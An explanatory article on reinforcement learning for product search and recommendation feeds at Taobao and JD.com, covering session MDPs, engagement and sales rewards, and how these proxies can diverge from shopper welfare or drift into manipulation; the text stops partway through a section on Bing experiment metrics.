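# Reinforcement learning for shopping search and recommendation: engagement objectives, user welfare and manipulation

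## How shopping platforms rank products and what reinforcement learning adds

Online marketplaces list far more products than anyone could look through, so they use software to pick a few for each shopper and put them in order. This software usually predicts something about each product, such as the chance that the shopper will click on it, and sorts the products by that prediction. Since about 2018, engineers at Alibaba, which runs the Chinese marketplace Taobao, and at its rival JD.com have also published systems that use reinforcement learning. This is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of choices that earns the largest total reward. In a shop, the choices are which products to display, and the reward is whatever the engineers decide to count, such as sales, clicks or return visits. A system that maximizes this reward won't necessarily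 show shoppers what they want.

### A search for cola, and a feed with no query

Hu, Da and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning to Rank in E-Commerce Search Engine*, describe a typical search on Taobao. A shopper types "Cola" into the phone app. The search engine scores every related item and displays the top few, perhaps ten, as the first page. The shopper opens one or two. If nothing appeals, or the shopper wants more to compare, they request the next page, and the engine scores the remaining items again and displays a new batch. This continues until the shopper buys something or leaves. The series of result pages for one query is a search session, and Hu and colleagues observe that sessions ending in a purchase run to several rounds.

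Shopping platforms choose the products on each page in stages. Taobao search first retrieves candidates and then ranks them. According to *LLMs as Sparse Retrievers* (2025), it retrieves them through several channels, including keyword matching, image-and-text matching and the shopper's own history. *OmniPreRank* (Kou, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes Taobao's advertising system, which starts with up to 16,000 candidate advertisements. A single model makes the first two cuts, using its first layer to reduce the candidates to 2,000 and its remaining layers to reduce those to 400. Both cuts use a predicted ranking signal multiplied by a bid, along with some business rules. A separate model that needs more computation then ranks the remaining advertisements. A product cut at an early stage cannot return later, and the shopper never learns that it was a candidate.

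A recommendation feed has the same back-and-forth without the query. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Page-wise Recommendations* (2018) describes it, the app shows a page of products, the shopper clicks, skips or scrolls on, and the app responds with another page. When someone types "cola" and gets printer paper, both the shopper and the engineer reading the log know that the search has failed. A feed offers no such check, because the only evidence of what the shopper wants is their past behaviour. Feeds also tend to be much more personalised than search results, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out.

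### Scoring each product and sorting the list

The standard technique before reinforcement learning is supervised learning to rank, in which a model learns from past examples with known answers. *On Application of Learning to Rank for E-Commerce Search* (Karmaker Santu, Sondhi and Zhai, 2017) studied it on 2,800 queries and a catalogue of five million products. The model's inputs, called features, describe the query, the product (such as its ratings and total sales), and how well the two match. For the query "blue iPhone 6 case", colour and category are both matching features. Category should count for more, because a shopper might settle for a popular black case but will not accept a phone.

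Finding the known answers is harder. A search for "14 inch laptop" can bring up hundreds of machines that all match. A hired rater has no grounds for preferring one over another, but shoppers are much more likely to buy some of them because of price, brand or battery life. When Karmaker Santu and colleagues compared paid crowdworkers' ratings with the shop's logs, many products with the top rating had been shown many times but clicked at most once. Engineers therefore take their answers from the logs. The click-through rate is clicks divided by the number of times the product appeared for that query, and the order rate is orders divided by the same number. The add-to-cart ratio is cart additions divided by clicks. Revenue per appearance also takes price into account. Order rate was the most robust training target, because models trained on it usually predicted the other measures well too.

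There are several ways to fit a model to such labels, which Kabir, Al Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on E-Commerce Learning to Rank*, sort into pointwise, pairwise and listwise methods. A pointwise method predicts each product's label separately. A pairwise method takes two products with scores s₁ and s₂ and turns the gap between them into a probability that the first belongs above the second:

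P = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ(s₁ − s₂)))

Here σ sets how sharply the probability changes with the gap in scores. With σ at 1, a gap of 2 gives a probability of about 0.88. Training then adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the order in the data. A listwise method does something similar for a whole ordering at once. Platforms keep their core ranking algorithms private, so how any particular shop combines these methods is mostly unknown.

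All these methods are limited because they treat each page as a separate problem that ends once the system has shown a list and collected the response. Hu and colleagues criticize earlier work on search for this, and Stray and colleagues found in 2022 that most recommenders in use predicted only the immediate response to the next set of items.

### Counting later pages and later visits

In reinforcement learning terms, the state of the cola search when the platform chooses a ranking consists of the query, the pages shown so far and the fact that the shopper is still there. The action is the next ranking. The reward is a number that follows the action, say 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. The ranking policy is the rule that selects an action in each state. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another form a Markov decision process (MDP), the usual mathematical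 model for repeated decisions.

The policy is trained to maximize expected cumulative reward, which is the sum of rewards over one or many sessions. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0, only the reward from the current page counts, and at γ = 1, a purchase on page five counts as much as one on page one.

Suppose there are two ways to order the first page for "cola", and a hundred shoppers see each. With ordering A, 10 buy immediately, 30 go on to page two and the rest leave. With ordering B, 8 buy immediately and 60 go on. In both cases a tenth of those who reach page two buy there, and nobody goes further. The totals are:

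- A: 10 + γ × 3
- B: 8 + γ × 6

A system that considers only the present page picks A, which scores 10 to B's 8. B scores higher once γ exceeds two-thirds, and at γ = 1 it leads by 14 to 13. Reinforcement learning attracts platforms because it can find a real extra sale that page-by-page prediction would miss.

The same sum also shows where trouble can start. The result would be the same whether the extra 30 shoppers turned the page because ordering B gave them a useful range of bottles to compare or because it kept the bottle most of them had come for off the first page.

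For a feed, the argument extends to later visits as well as later pages. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, written partly at JD.com, argue that clicks alone are a poor goal when the stream never ends, because repetitive or dull items drive people away. Their reward can therefore include how far the user scrolls and how soon the user returns. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Search, Recommendation, and Online Advertising*, argue more generally that a product with a small immediate reward may contribute a great deal in the long run, and that older methods would pass over it. One example might be a good first purchase in an unfamiliar category. Shoppers could easily benefit from a system that takes these long-run effects into account.

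### What the log holds and what the shopper gets

Engagement is measured user activity, including clicks, purchases, and signs that take longer to observe, such as browsing length and return visits. Zou and colleagues reason that people come back sooner when recommendations satisfy them, so a short gap between visits can indicate satisfaction. That is a sensible guess, but people also come back out of habit or because their last order was wrong.

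A proxy objective is a quantity that engineers optimise in place of what they actually want. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, discuss recommenders in general and accept that engagement carries some information about what people value, but deny that the two are the same. Someone may reply to a post in anger, or click on an item only to find out what it is. Industry terms can obscure the difference between the proxy and the goal. Zhan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TSGR*, describe a retrieval system, now in full use in Taobao search, that favours "high-value" items. When it orders similar products, it measures their value by the number of clicks they received over the past 30 days. They report its success partly as a 1.64% rise in gross merchandise volume (GMV), the total price of the goods sold.

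User welfare is how well off the shopper is as a result, which the log does not record. For the cola buyer, it might mean getting the right drink at a fair price without wasting fifteen minutes.

### Learning a taste, changing it, and manipulating

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them. If a person keeps seeing sugar-free cola and begins to buy it, the system may have found a taste they already had, or showing them the cola may have created it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, stress that it is hard to tell from behaviour which has happened, since predictions improve and purchases go up in both cases.

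A shift in a user's preferences is not necessarily bad. Ashton and Franklin propose judging it by the person's meta-preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would be glad to like them. On their view, a recommender that changed this taste would help that author, while one that deepened a habit its user wanted to drop would do harm. They admit the proposal has a weakness, because a system might also influence the meta-preferences.

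Manipulation is harder to define. Stray and colleagues use the word for unwanted changes in attitude or behaviour, even unintentional ones. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds no agreed definition and sets out four conditions that definitions draw on: an incentive to influence the person, intent, covertness and harm. The last three are each disputed. The paper distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by whether the person is aware of the influence and assents to it. A shopper who reads a truthful notice of a discount, understands its purpose and decides to buy has been persuaded.

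Carroll and colleagues think influence probably must be hidden to count as manipulation. Ashton and Franklin disagree, and ordinary examples support them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes, nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet most people would call them manipulative.

Whether manipulation must involve harm is no easier to settle. Some manipulation benefits its target, and few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it does damage. But without a harm condition, the definition could cover nearly every useful system, because nearly all of them influence people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that is meant to change what students believe by ordering mathematics exercises so that they learn faster.

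Intent is a difficult criterion for manipulation to apply to a ranking policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of an interface and keeps those that raise purchases. It could settle on tricks that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One response is to drop the requirement of intent, and another is to deny that this is manipulation at all. A third is to ask whether the designers took enough care to avoid such results. This seems the most useful for judging a shop, since a company can document the care it took. Carroll and colleagues warn that if intent is left out entirely, a system that once did something harmful by chance while trying out options would count as a manipulator.

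Some influence is unavoidable, but according to the encyclopedia, that does not excuse every kind of influence. Passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into each other, yet this does not excuse a passenger who deliberately shoves a rival out of the door. The same reply applies to a platform that might defend its ranking by saying that some product has to come first. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, make a similar argument that some dish in a cafeteria has to sit at eye level.

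### When more activity serves the shopper

A system that maximises measured activity over time may or may not serve the person whose activity it measures, even if the platform cares only about its users. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, starting with the example of a party host who refills an empty bowl. The guests are probably pleased if the bowl held salad, but if it held potato chips, some of them were hoping the host would take it away.

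Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and counts as welfare only what the forward-looking self values. After each item, the forward-looking self still wants more with probability q. Separately, with probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. When p is zero, the average session lasts 1/(1 − q) items, all of them wanted, so engagement is a sound proxy for welfare. When p is above zero, the session continues for an average of p/(1 − p) items after the forward-looking self stops wanting more, and each of these takes up time the user would rather have spent elsewhere.

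If q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the user wants five items and consumes six on average. Better content might raise q to 0.9, which lengthens the average session to eleven items, ten of them wanted. More compulsive content might leave q unchanged and raise p to about 0.86, which also lengthens the average session to eleven items, but the user wanted only five of them. A test that measures average session length would show the same gain for both. The difference becomes visible only if p rises so far that the user's forward-looking self foresees the wasted time and stops coming.

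This model is theoretical and describes media platforms, where users don't pay per item. A shopper pays for an order, so an order is probably better evidence of what they really want than another minute of scrolling. Turning to page two of a search for cola also feels more like effort than temptation, so the model fits a shopping feed better than a search. Reinforcement learning makes the problem more serious in both settings because it can optimise over many steps. Carroll and colleagues note that no recommender can make someone addicted in a single step, but one that plans further ahead could do so gradually. Such planning could also benefit shoppers. Stray and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers had used reinforcement learning mostly to raise long-term engagement, and that with suitable measures it could plan for users' well-being instead.

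## Modelling a search session as a Markov decision process

Before engineers can train a ranking policy, they need a mathematical description of what can happen during a visit. In 2018, Hu and colleagues introduced the search session MDP (SSMDP) for product search. It treats each result page as one decision and ends the session when the shopper buys or leaves. The model has only a few definitions, so readers can easily check which parts of a shopper's experience count towards the total reward.

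### From one page to the next

In the model, a session such as the cola search starts with a query, a set of matching products and a page size K. For each page, the search engine chooses a ranking function to score the products it has not yet shown, then displays the top K. No product appears twice, so a session can last at most T pages, where T is the number of matching products divided by K, rounded up.

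Hu and colleagues call the record of all this the item page history. At the start, the history h₀ is just the query. After one page, h₁ is the query plus that page, and each new page extends it. Clicks are not part of the history. Once a shopper has seen the latest page in a history h, one of three things happens:

- The shopper buys something, with conversion probability b(h).
- The shopper leaves without buying, with abandonment probability l(h).
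- The shopper asks for the next page, with continuing probability c(h).

The shopper must buy, leave or continue, so c = 1 − b − l. Nobody can buy or leave before the first page appears, so c(h₀) = 1. After page T there are no more results to show, so the shopper must buy or leave.

Each state of the SSMDP combines a history h with one of these outcomes: "continuing after h", "bought after h" or "left after h". The last two end the session. If a shopper is continuing after history hₜ, the engine's choice of ranking function a determines the next page and therefore the new history, hₜ₊₁. The only possible next states are then "bought after hₜ₊₁", with probability b(hₜ₊₁), "left after hₜ₊₁", with probability l(hₜ₊₁), and "continuing after hₜ₊₁", with probability c(hₜ₊₁). The engine influences the shopper only through the page it displays, but that page can affect all three probabilities.

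In principle, an action can be any ranking function. In the versions Hu and colleagues built, it is a list of weights, one for each product feature, such as price or quality. A product's score is the weighted sum of its features. The policy on Taobao set 27 weights for each page, so it could give price little weight on page one and a lot on page two.

The reward is the price paid if the shopper buys, and zero otherwise. The formal definition uses m(h), the average price paid by those who buy after history h, because nobody can know in advance which product a shopper will choose. Training can use the actual price instead. Earlier work on learning from live users had mostly rewarded clicks, but Hu and colleagues chose sales because completed transactions matter more to a shop.

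### Why the history is enough

A Markov decision process requires that the next state depend only on the current state and action. The SSMDP meets this requirement because the state "continuing after hₜ" includes the query and every page so far, and therefore determines which products remain. Together with the next ranking function, this history determines page t + 1 and the three probabilities that follow it. Earlier states add no information because the history already contains them, and earlier ranking functions add none because they affected the shopper only through the pages in that history.

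The proof is sound but easy, because any process becomes Markovian if its state includes the whole past. The difficulty is that this creates too many states. Hu and colleagues' simulator offered 1,000 dresses, ten to a page, which allows about 10³⁰ different first pages, and no policy could learn a separate response to each. They therefore replaced the history with a summary, which in the simulator was 180 numbers drawn from the last four pages.

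The proof does not cover such summaries. On page six, a shopper may still remember a cheap dress from page one that is no longer in the system's state. The simulated shoppers reacted only to recent pages, so the simulation was unlikely to expose this problem.

### One average shopper, or many different ones

The SSMDP treats all users as a single environment, so its probabilities are averages over everyone who might have typed the query and seen those pages. Suppose half of the people who search for "Cola" want it sugar-free and half want the ordinary kind. If a page of sugar-free bottles sells to 20% of the first group and nobody in the second, the purchase probability b is 0.10. A page of ordinary bottles that sells to 20% of the second group and nobody in the first also has b = 0.10. The two pages are equally good by this measure, although each is useless to half the shoppers.

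For its live system, Taobao therefore used a state of 90 numbers that describe the user and the query as well as the pages. Hu and colleagues explain that the service has to handle every type of user and any query. With a shopper's features in the state, the policy can distinguish a 20% chance of a sale from no chance. This should help the sugar-free drinker find the right bottle. But nothing in the reward would stop the policy from using the same features to rank more expensive bottles first for people who rarely compare prices.

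A system can also infer the shopper's type during the session. *One-Shot Session Recommendation Systems with Combinatorial Items* (2016) models a user of hidden type who responds to each set of items by picking one or ending the session. The system keeps a probability for each type and updates it after every choice. If the user picks a sugar-free bottle from the first set, the system raises the probability that they are a sugar-free drinker before choosing the second set. A pure SSMDP cannot do this because its history does not include clicks.

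Models in which the system must infer a hidden state are called partially observable. In a 2014 example listed in the survey by Zhao, Xia and colleagues, Luo and colleagues treated a search session as a cooperative game in which the user and the search engine work towards a joint reward. In the SSMDP, by contrast, the shopper is part of the environment and has probabilities of acting but no payoff.

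### Why the session value equals expected sales

Take any fixed ranking policy, and write b₁, c₁ and m₁ for the conversion probability, continuing probability and average price on page one, b₂, c₂ and m₂ for those on page two, and so on. To reach page three, a shopper must continue after page one and again after page two, which happens with probability c₁c₂. The expected takings from page three are therefore c₁c₂b₃m₃. Multiplying each page's takings by the discount rate γ once for every page of delay gives the value of the session:

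V = b₁m₁ + γc₁b₂m₂ + γ²c₁c₂b₃m₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹c₁c₂…c_{T−1}b_T m_T

Expected GMV for the session is the same sum without the discounting, because a sale on page three brings in as much money as a sale on page one:

GMV = b₁m₁ + c₁b₂m₂ + c₁c₂b₃m₃ + … + c₁c₂…c_{T−1}b_T m_T

When γ = 1, the two sums agree term by term, so a policy that maximises total reward also maximises expected GMV. When γ is below 1, every term after the first is either smaller than its counterpart or zero, so V can never exceed GMV. Hu and colleagues state that the two are equal only at γ = 1. There is a trivial exception, since they are also equal if nobody ever buys after page one. (The first line of the published GMV formula multiplies the last term by one continuing probability too many. The second line, which the proof relies on, is right.)

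The result is intuitive because the continuing probabilities already reduce the weight of later sales. A purchase on page five adds little to the total if few people get that far, and a discount rate below 1 would reduce its weight a second time. In the simulation, γ = 1 also produced the highest sales, 2% above the next-best setting.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a search engine needs to consider future rewards. The inequality alone does not establish this, because a discounted objective might understate every policy's sales and still rank the policies correctly. The conclusion also depends on the goal being GMV, which *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024), a survey, calls the "gold standard" by which most platforms measure success. Other goals can justify other discount rates. *One-Shot Session Recommendation Systems* uses a rate below 1 because each further item a new user views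 may add less than the last to the chance that they will register.

### Two rankings over two pages

The earlier cola example counted purchases, but the next one counts money, as the SSMDP does. In it, two rankings each fill two pages, and no shopper looks past the second page.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Buy on page one | 10%, at a price of 20 | 4%, at a price of 20 |
| Leave after page one | 30% | 16% |
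| Continue to page two | 60% | 80% |
| Buy on page two, among those who reach it | 10%, at a price of 20 | 15%, at a price of 30 |

Page one of ranking A brings in 0.10 × 20 = 2.0 per shopper, and page two adds 0.60 × 0.10 × 20 = 1.2. For ranking B the amounts are 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 and 0.80 × 0.15 × 30 = 3.6. The session values are:

- A: 2.0 + 1.2γ
- B: 0.8 + 3.6γ

At γ = 0, ranking A is worth 2.0 and ranking B is worth 0.8. At γ = 1, A is worth 3.2 and B is worth 4.4. Both are worth 2.6 at γ = 0.5, so any lower value of γ would select A, even though it has the lower GMV. Hu and colleagues' argument depends on cases like this.

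Under both rankings, 16% of shoppers buy, but B's GMV is 37.5% higher because its buyers pay 27.5 on average, compared with 20 for A's. Under A, 10% of shoppers buy on page one and 6% on page two, compared with 4% and 12% under B. B also sends 80% of shoppers to a second page, while A sends 60%.

The numbers do not establish that B exploits its shoppers, because the bottles at 30 may be better, and the numbers do not include how much the buyers value what they bought. *The Limits of Search Algorithms* (2025), an economic model of a platform that decides which seller a consumer sees first, measures a buyer's surplus as the value of the product to her minus its price. In *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, Ma (2026) defines the user's payoff as the relevance of the best item found, minus a fixed amount for every item inspected. The SSMDP includes neither the product's value to the buyer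 nor a deduction for inspecting items, and it counts the price as a gain, although it is a loss for the buyer.

Let s be the money value of the time and effort a shopper spends looking through one page. For every hundred shoppers, A displays 160 pages and B displays 180, and each ranking has 16 buyers. Shoppers as a group do better under B only if B's buyers value their purchases, on average, at over 7.5 + 1.25s more than A's buyers value theirs. If s is 1, the gap has to exceed 8.75. A sales log records the prices and the pages, but not how much buyers value their purchases.

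Putting the better products on page two can also be good for the shopper. In the theoretical model of *Sales Policies for a Virtual Assistant* (2020), even an agent that maximises consumer surplus shows a patient shopper products in ascending order of value, because the shopper benefits from seeing more of them. Ma's model suggests a less welcome reason why B might keep people looking. An excellent item ends the search because the user is satisfied, and a very poor one can end it because the user gives up on the page, so a mediocre item is the most likely to keep the user going. A first page on which 4% buy and 80% continue could easily be a page of mediocre bottles.

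The best evidence on how often real rankings resemble B comes from hotels. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, used data on 166,039 Expedia searches, about 30% of which had shown the hotels in random order. The random order makes it possible to separate the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality. Cheaper hotels and hotels that were more attractive overall gained more bookings from a higher position. A ranking that pushed expensive, unattractive hotels would therefore lose too many bookings to maximise revenue. Greminger then fitted a model of how people search and simulated rankings designed for revenue, number of bookings and consumer welfare. Each ranking improved all three outcomes compared with Expedia's own, and there was little conflict between the three objectives.

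That is reassuring, and it shows how much the two-page example depends on B losing no sales overall. But Greminger also reports that Compiani and colleagues (2024) found substantial conflict between revenue and welfare in the same data. Greminger attributes the difference to the search models. In Greminger's model, a hotel's position determines whether people discover it, while in Compiani and colleagues' model it determines how much effort it takes to examine the hotel. Both teams simulated their rankings and did not test them on live customers.

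### A feed that ends when the user leaves

In *Maximizing Cumulative User Engagement in Sequential Recommendation* (2020), Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, built a similar model for a shopping feed that shows one item at a time. The state is the number of the current step until the user leaves, when the process enters an absorbing state, which it never exits. The aim is to maximise the total number of clicks before the user leaves.

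Let r₁ be the probability that the user clicks on the first item, and l₁ the probability that the user leaves after seeing it. The expected number of clicks is:

r₁ + (1 − l₁)r₂ + (1 − l₁)(1 − l₂)r₃ + …

This has the same form as the GMV sum, with 1 − l in place of the continuing probability. In the SSMDP, though, a sale earns a reward and ends the session, whereas here the session can continue after a rewarded click. The policy can therefore increase its total reward both by showing items that people click on and by showing items that stop them leaving.

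Zhao, Zhou and colleagues treat this as a stochastic shortest path problem, in which the task is to find the shortest route to a destination when each move has only a certain probability of leading to a given place. The destination is the absorbing state, and each click counts as negative length, so the shortest path is the one with the most clicks before the user leaves.

The planner works backwards from the last step, where it picks the item with the highest click probability. At each earlier step, it picks the item with the highest r + (1 − l)V, where r is the probability of a click, l is the probability that the item makes the user leave, and V is the expected number of clicks from the rest of the session if the user stays. Suppose one item has a 30% chance of a click and a 20% chance of making the user leave, and for another item the chances are 20% and 5%. If V is 2, the first item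 scores 0.3 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.9 and the second scores 0.2 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.1. The planner therefore shows the second item, although the user is less likely to click on it. It does so whenever V is greater than two-thirds.

This method is fast enough to run separately for each session, using click and quit probabilities estimated for that user. It is fast because the state contains only the step number. However, this means the planner has no record of what it has already shown, and the best plan may repeat an item. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues had to add a rule to remove duplicates, so the resulting plan is no longer guaranteed to be the best one.

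Quit probabilities are harder to estimate than click probabilities, because the log records which batch of items a user saw before leaving, but not which item made them leave. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues assume that a user who continues found at least one item in the batch acceptable, and that a user who leaves disliked them all. They train a classifier on the batches after which users left and on the item that looks most acceptable in each batch after which the user continued. They then use the new classifier to choose the most acceptable items again, and repeat the process until the choices stop changing. Finally, they convert the classifier's scores into probabilities.

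The quit model's assumption that users leave because they dislike the items is questionable. In Ma's model, a user may stop because the page was useless or because the first item was exactly right, and browsing depth doesn't show which. Real searches give Ma's model some support. On public logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, a ranker trained on how far people looked agreed better with expert judgments of relevance than comparable rankers trained on clicks. Shoppers often open a feed with no particular need, so a good item may be less likely to end the visit there than in a search. Still, some people close the app because they have found what they wanted, and the quit model would count the items that satisfied them as disliked.

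Zhao, Zhou and colleagues first tested the planner offline, on the browsing records of 1,000 users. They compared it with a greedy method that always shows the item with the highest click probability. With plans of 50 steps and no repeated items, the planner's predicted clicks were 3.6 times as high as the greedy method's, and its predicted browsing length was 7.5 times as high. Users were predicted to click on 15% of the items they saw, compared with 31% under the greedy method. All these predictions were made with the same probabilities that the planner used to choose items.

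The live results were much smaller and showed a different pattern. Over one week on a large shopping app, the greedy method had 0.9296 times the planner's clicks and 0.944 times its browsing length. The planner thus raised clicks by about 7.6%, reported as "over 7%", and browsing length by about 5.9%. Clicks per item rose slightly, so on these figures the planner did not get its extra clicks by making the feed less interesting. The published comparison does not cover purchases, so it does not show whether the extra clicks led to anything that users wanted to buy.

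The incentive to prolong a session arises when the model lets the user's probability of leaving depend on what the system shows. *SOBA* (2020), a model of recommendations in applications such as YouTube, instead assumes that a user leaves with the same probability after every request, whatever the recommendations. A policy trained on that model cannot raise its reward by keeping people longer, but it also cannot learn that bad recommendations drive them away. This is presumably why a shop would want a model in which leaving depends on the recommendations.

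### What happens after the last page

In the SSMDP a purchase ends the session, so nothing that happens afterwards, such as a return, can change the reward. Company accounts can also leave out what happens after an order. In its annual report for the year to March 2021, Alibaba defined GMV as the value of confirmed orders "regardless of how, or whether, the buyer and seller settle the transaction".

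This now matters a great deal for clothes, the category that Hu and colleagues simulated. The Chinese newspaper 经济观察报 (2026), in *双十一退货率为何成了“不能说的秘密”* (roughly, "Why the Singles' Day return rate became an unmentionable secret"), cites an industry association's figure of 50% to 60% for the average return rate of women's clothes bought online in the first half of 2026. It blames the returns mainly on goods that don't match buyers' expectations. The problem was probably smaller when Hu and colleagues wrote. The founder of a Taobao clothes shop told Lu, in *Online Sales of Women's Clothing in China Come Under Threat*, that her return rate was around 20% before it began to climb in 2022, and that it eventually reached about 70%. A supplier described a client whose sales of 100 million yuan shrank to 20 million after returns.

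Product returns could reverse the result of the two-page example. If A's buyers send back a fifth of what they bought by value, A's net sales are 2.56 per shopper. B's net sales fall below that if its buyers send back more than about 42%. An SSMDP at γ = 1 would choose B regardless of these returns.

Regret is harder to count because it may leave no record. A buyer may keep a dress she wishes she hadn't ordered, and someone may regret an evening spent scrolling a feed, as in the long but unrewarding sessions that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. The feed model would score that evening highly if it produced clicks.

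Neither model subtracts anything for the shopper's time. In the two-page example, 84 of every 100 shoppers buy nothing under each ranking. Of these, 54 look through both pages before giving up under A and 68 do under B, but the reward is zero for all 84. A discount rate γ below 1 would slightly penalise delay, but only for shoppers who eventually buy, and Hu and colleagues set γ to 1.

The SSMDP also leaves out later visits. If B's shoppers leave annoyed and go to JD.com next time, the model records no loss. But this omission also means that training does not reward a policy for building habits that bring shoppers back next week. Training creates that incentive only when the reward covers more than one visit.

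Both models also take the shopper's tastes as given. Within one search, the SSMDP allows earlier pages to affect later choices, because b depends on the whole history. If a first page full of bottles at 40 makes 30 look reasonable on page two, the policy can learn to use that effect, and the model does not distinguish a shopper who has learned something useful about prices from one who has been misled. Between searches, the SSMDP has no variable for taste. If months of ranking B accustomed people to paying 30 for cola, engineers who re-estimated b and m from new logs would find only that shoppers were now willing to pay more.

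## Choosing the reward: what clicks, sales and return visits measure and miss

The reward came from sales for Taobao's search policy and from clicks for the feed planner, but either model could use another measure from the platform's logs without any change to its mathematics. The main candidates are clicks, browsing length, purchases, GMV, advertising revenue and return visits. Each carries some information about how well the shopper is doing but can rise even when the shopper does worse. Training pushes a policy towards anything that raises the reward, so whoever chooses the reward needs to know what could raise it besides serving the shopper well.

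### Clicks and browsing length

Clicks are convenient for training because they arrive within seconds and in large numbers. A click indicates that a product looked worth opening compared with the others on the screen. But people click before they know much about the product, so a poor product with a misleading photograph can get as many clicks as a good one.

What people do in the few seconds after a click is more informative than the click itself. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied this at Pinterest, an app for browsing and saving images, in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. People who left an image within a second of opening it were much less likely to go on to save something, and more likely to end the session, than people who looked for longer. These brief openings were about as common as saves, so a system rewarded for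 every opening would often be rewarded for showing images that disappointed people.

Browsing length is harder to interpret, since people also browse for longer when they can't find what they want or can't stop. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues, with its impulsive and forward-looking selves, can put a value on the time lost. Let each item that the forward-looking self wants be worth v, and let the time spent on any item cost W. With q and p as before, a visit is worth on average:

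(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term is the net value of the items the user wanted, and the second is the time lost on the rest. With v = 3 and W = 1, the earlier example works out as follows:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Better | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.86 | 11 | 4 |
| As compulsive as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.91 | 15 | 0 |

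Beyond that point the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p can change, the content that maximises session length leaves the user with a value of zero.

They also consider content that becomes more enjoyable as it becomes more compulsive. Session length and value to the user then rise together at first, but value later falls as sessions keep getting longer, and the longest session again leaves the user with nothing. A platform that nudges session length upwards might therefore do no harm, but one that maximises it would. To find the point where value starts to fall, the platform needs other evidence, such as users' answers when asked afterwards whether their time was well spent.

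### When the tempting product wins

People can also choose the wrong item, however long they browse. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give every item two values. Enrichment is the benefit the user gets from it, and temptation is an appeal that affects the choice but adds nothing to the benefit. When choosing, the user gives each option a score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

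Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment. The user picks the option with the highest score, and one option is always outside the platform, such as closing the app. The recommender's goal is to maximise the enrichment the user gets, on or off the platform.

Anwar and colleagues had films and videos in mind, but the model also works for a shopping feed. Suppose a shopper has λ = 0.25:

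| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, durable kettle | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Stylish, well-made kettle | 7 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Novelty gadget | 1 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Closing the app | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |

A policy trained on this shopper's choices would show the gadget, which gives them 1 when closing the app would have given them 5. Showing the plain kettle, the most useful product, wouldn't help, because the shopper finds it dull and would close the app. The best recommendation is the stylish kettle, which is tempting enough that the shopper chooses it over closing the app, and gives them 7. Showing the gadget next to it would reduce that to 1, whereas in standard models an extra option at worst takes a little of the user's time. If the shopper's alternative were worth more than any product they were likely to choose, such as sleep before an exam, the best recommendation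 would be something they would ignore, or nothing.

Ratings could reveal the problem. In the model, people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. If the weight in ratings is 0.75, both kettles score 6.5 and the gadget scores 3. This assumption seems reasonable for ratings given after a month of use, but less so for ratings given on the day the parcel arrives.

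Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. But recommending by clicks worked better than recommending by ratings when the alternatives outside the platform were tempting and of little value, because it kept users away from those alternatives. The simulated users followed the model exactly, so the experiment can't show how closely real people resemble them. A further test used real film ratings but also had to simulate which films people would choose.

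*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies the comparison with outside options to suggesting outings. Its system suggests one only if the user's expected regret, compared with the best available alternative, is below a set limit. The study also relies on simulation, because nobody can observe what a person would have experienced without the recommendation.

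### How a bug at Bing raised revenue

Live experiments have shown that making a service worse can improve its metrics. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. The bug therefore looked like a success by the executives' two main long-term goals, a larger share of all web queries and more revenue per search.

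People whose first search failed had to search again, which raised the number of queries. They also clicked on more advertisements, because the advertisements were now more relevant relative to the results around them. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money until its customers go elsewhere.

Bing needed a measure that would fall when the service got worse. Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

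queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

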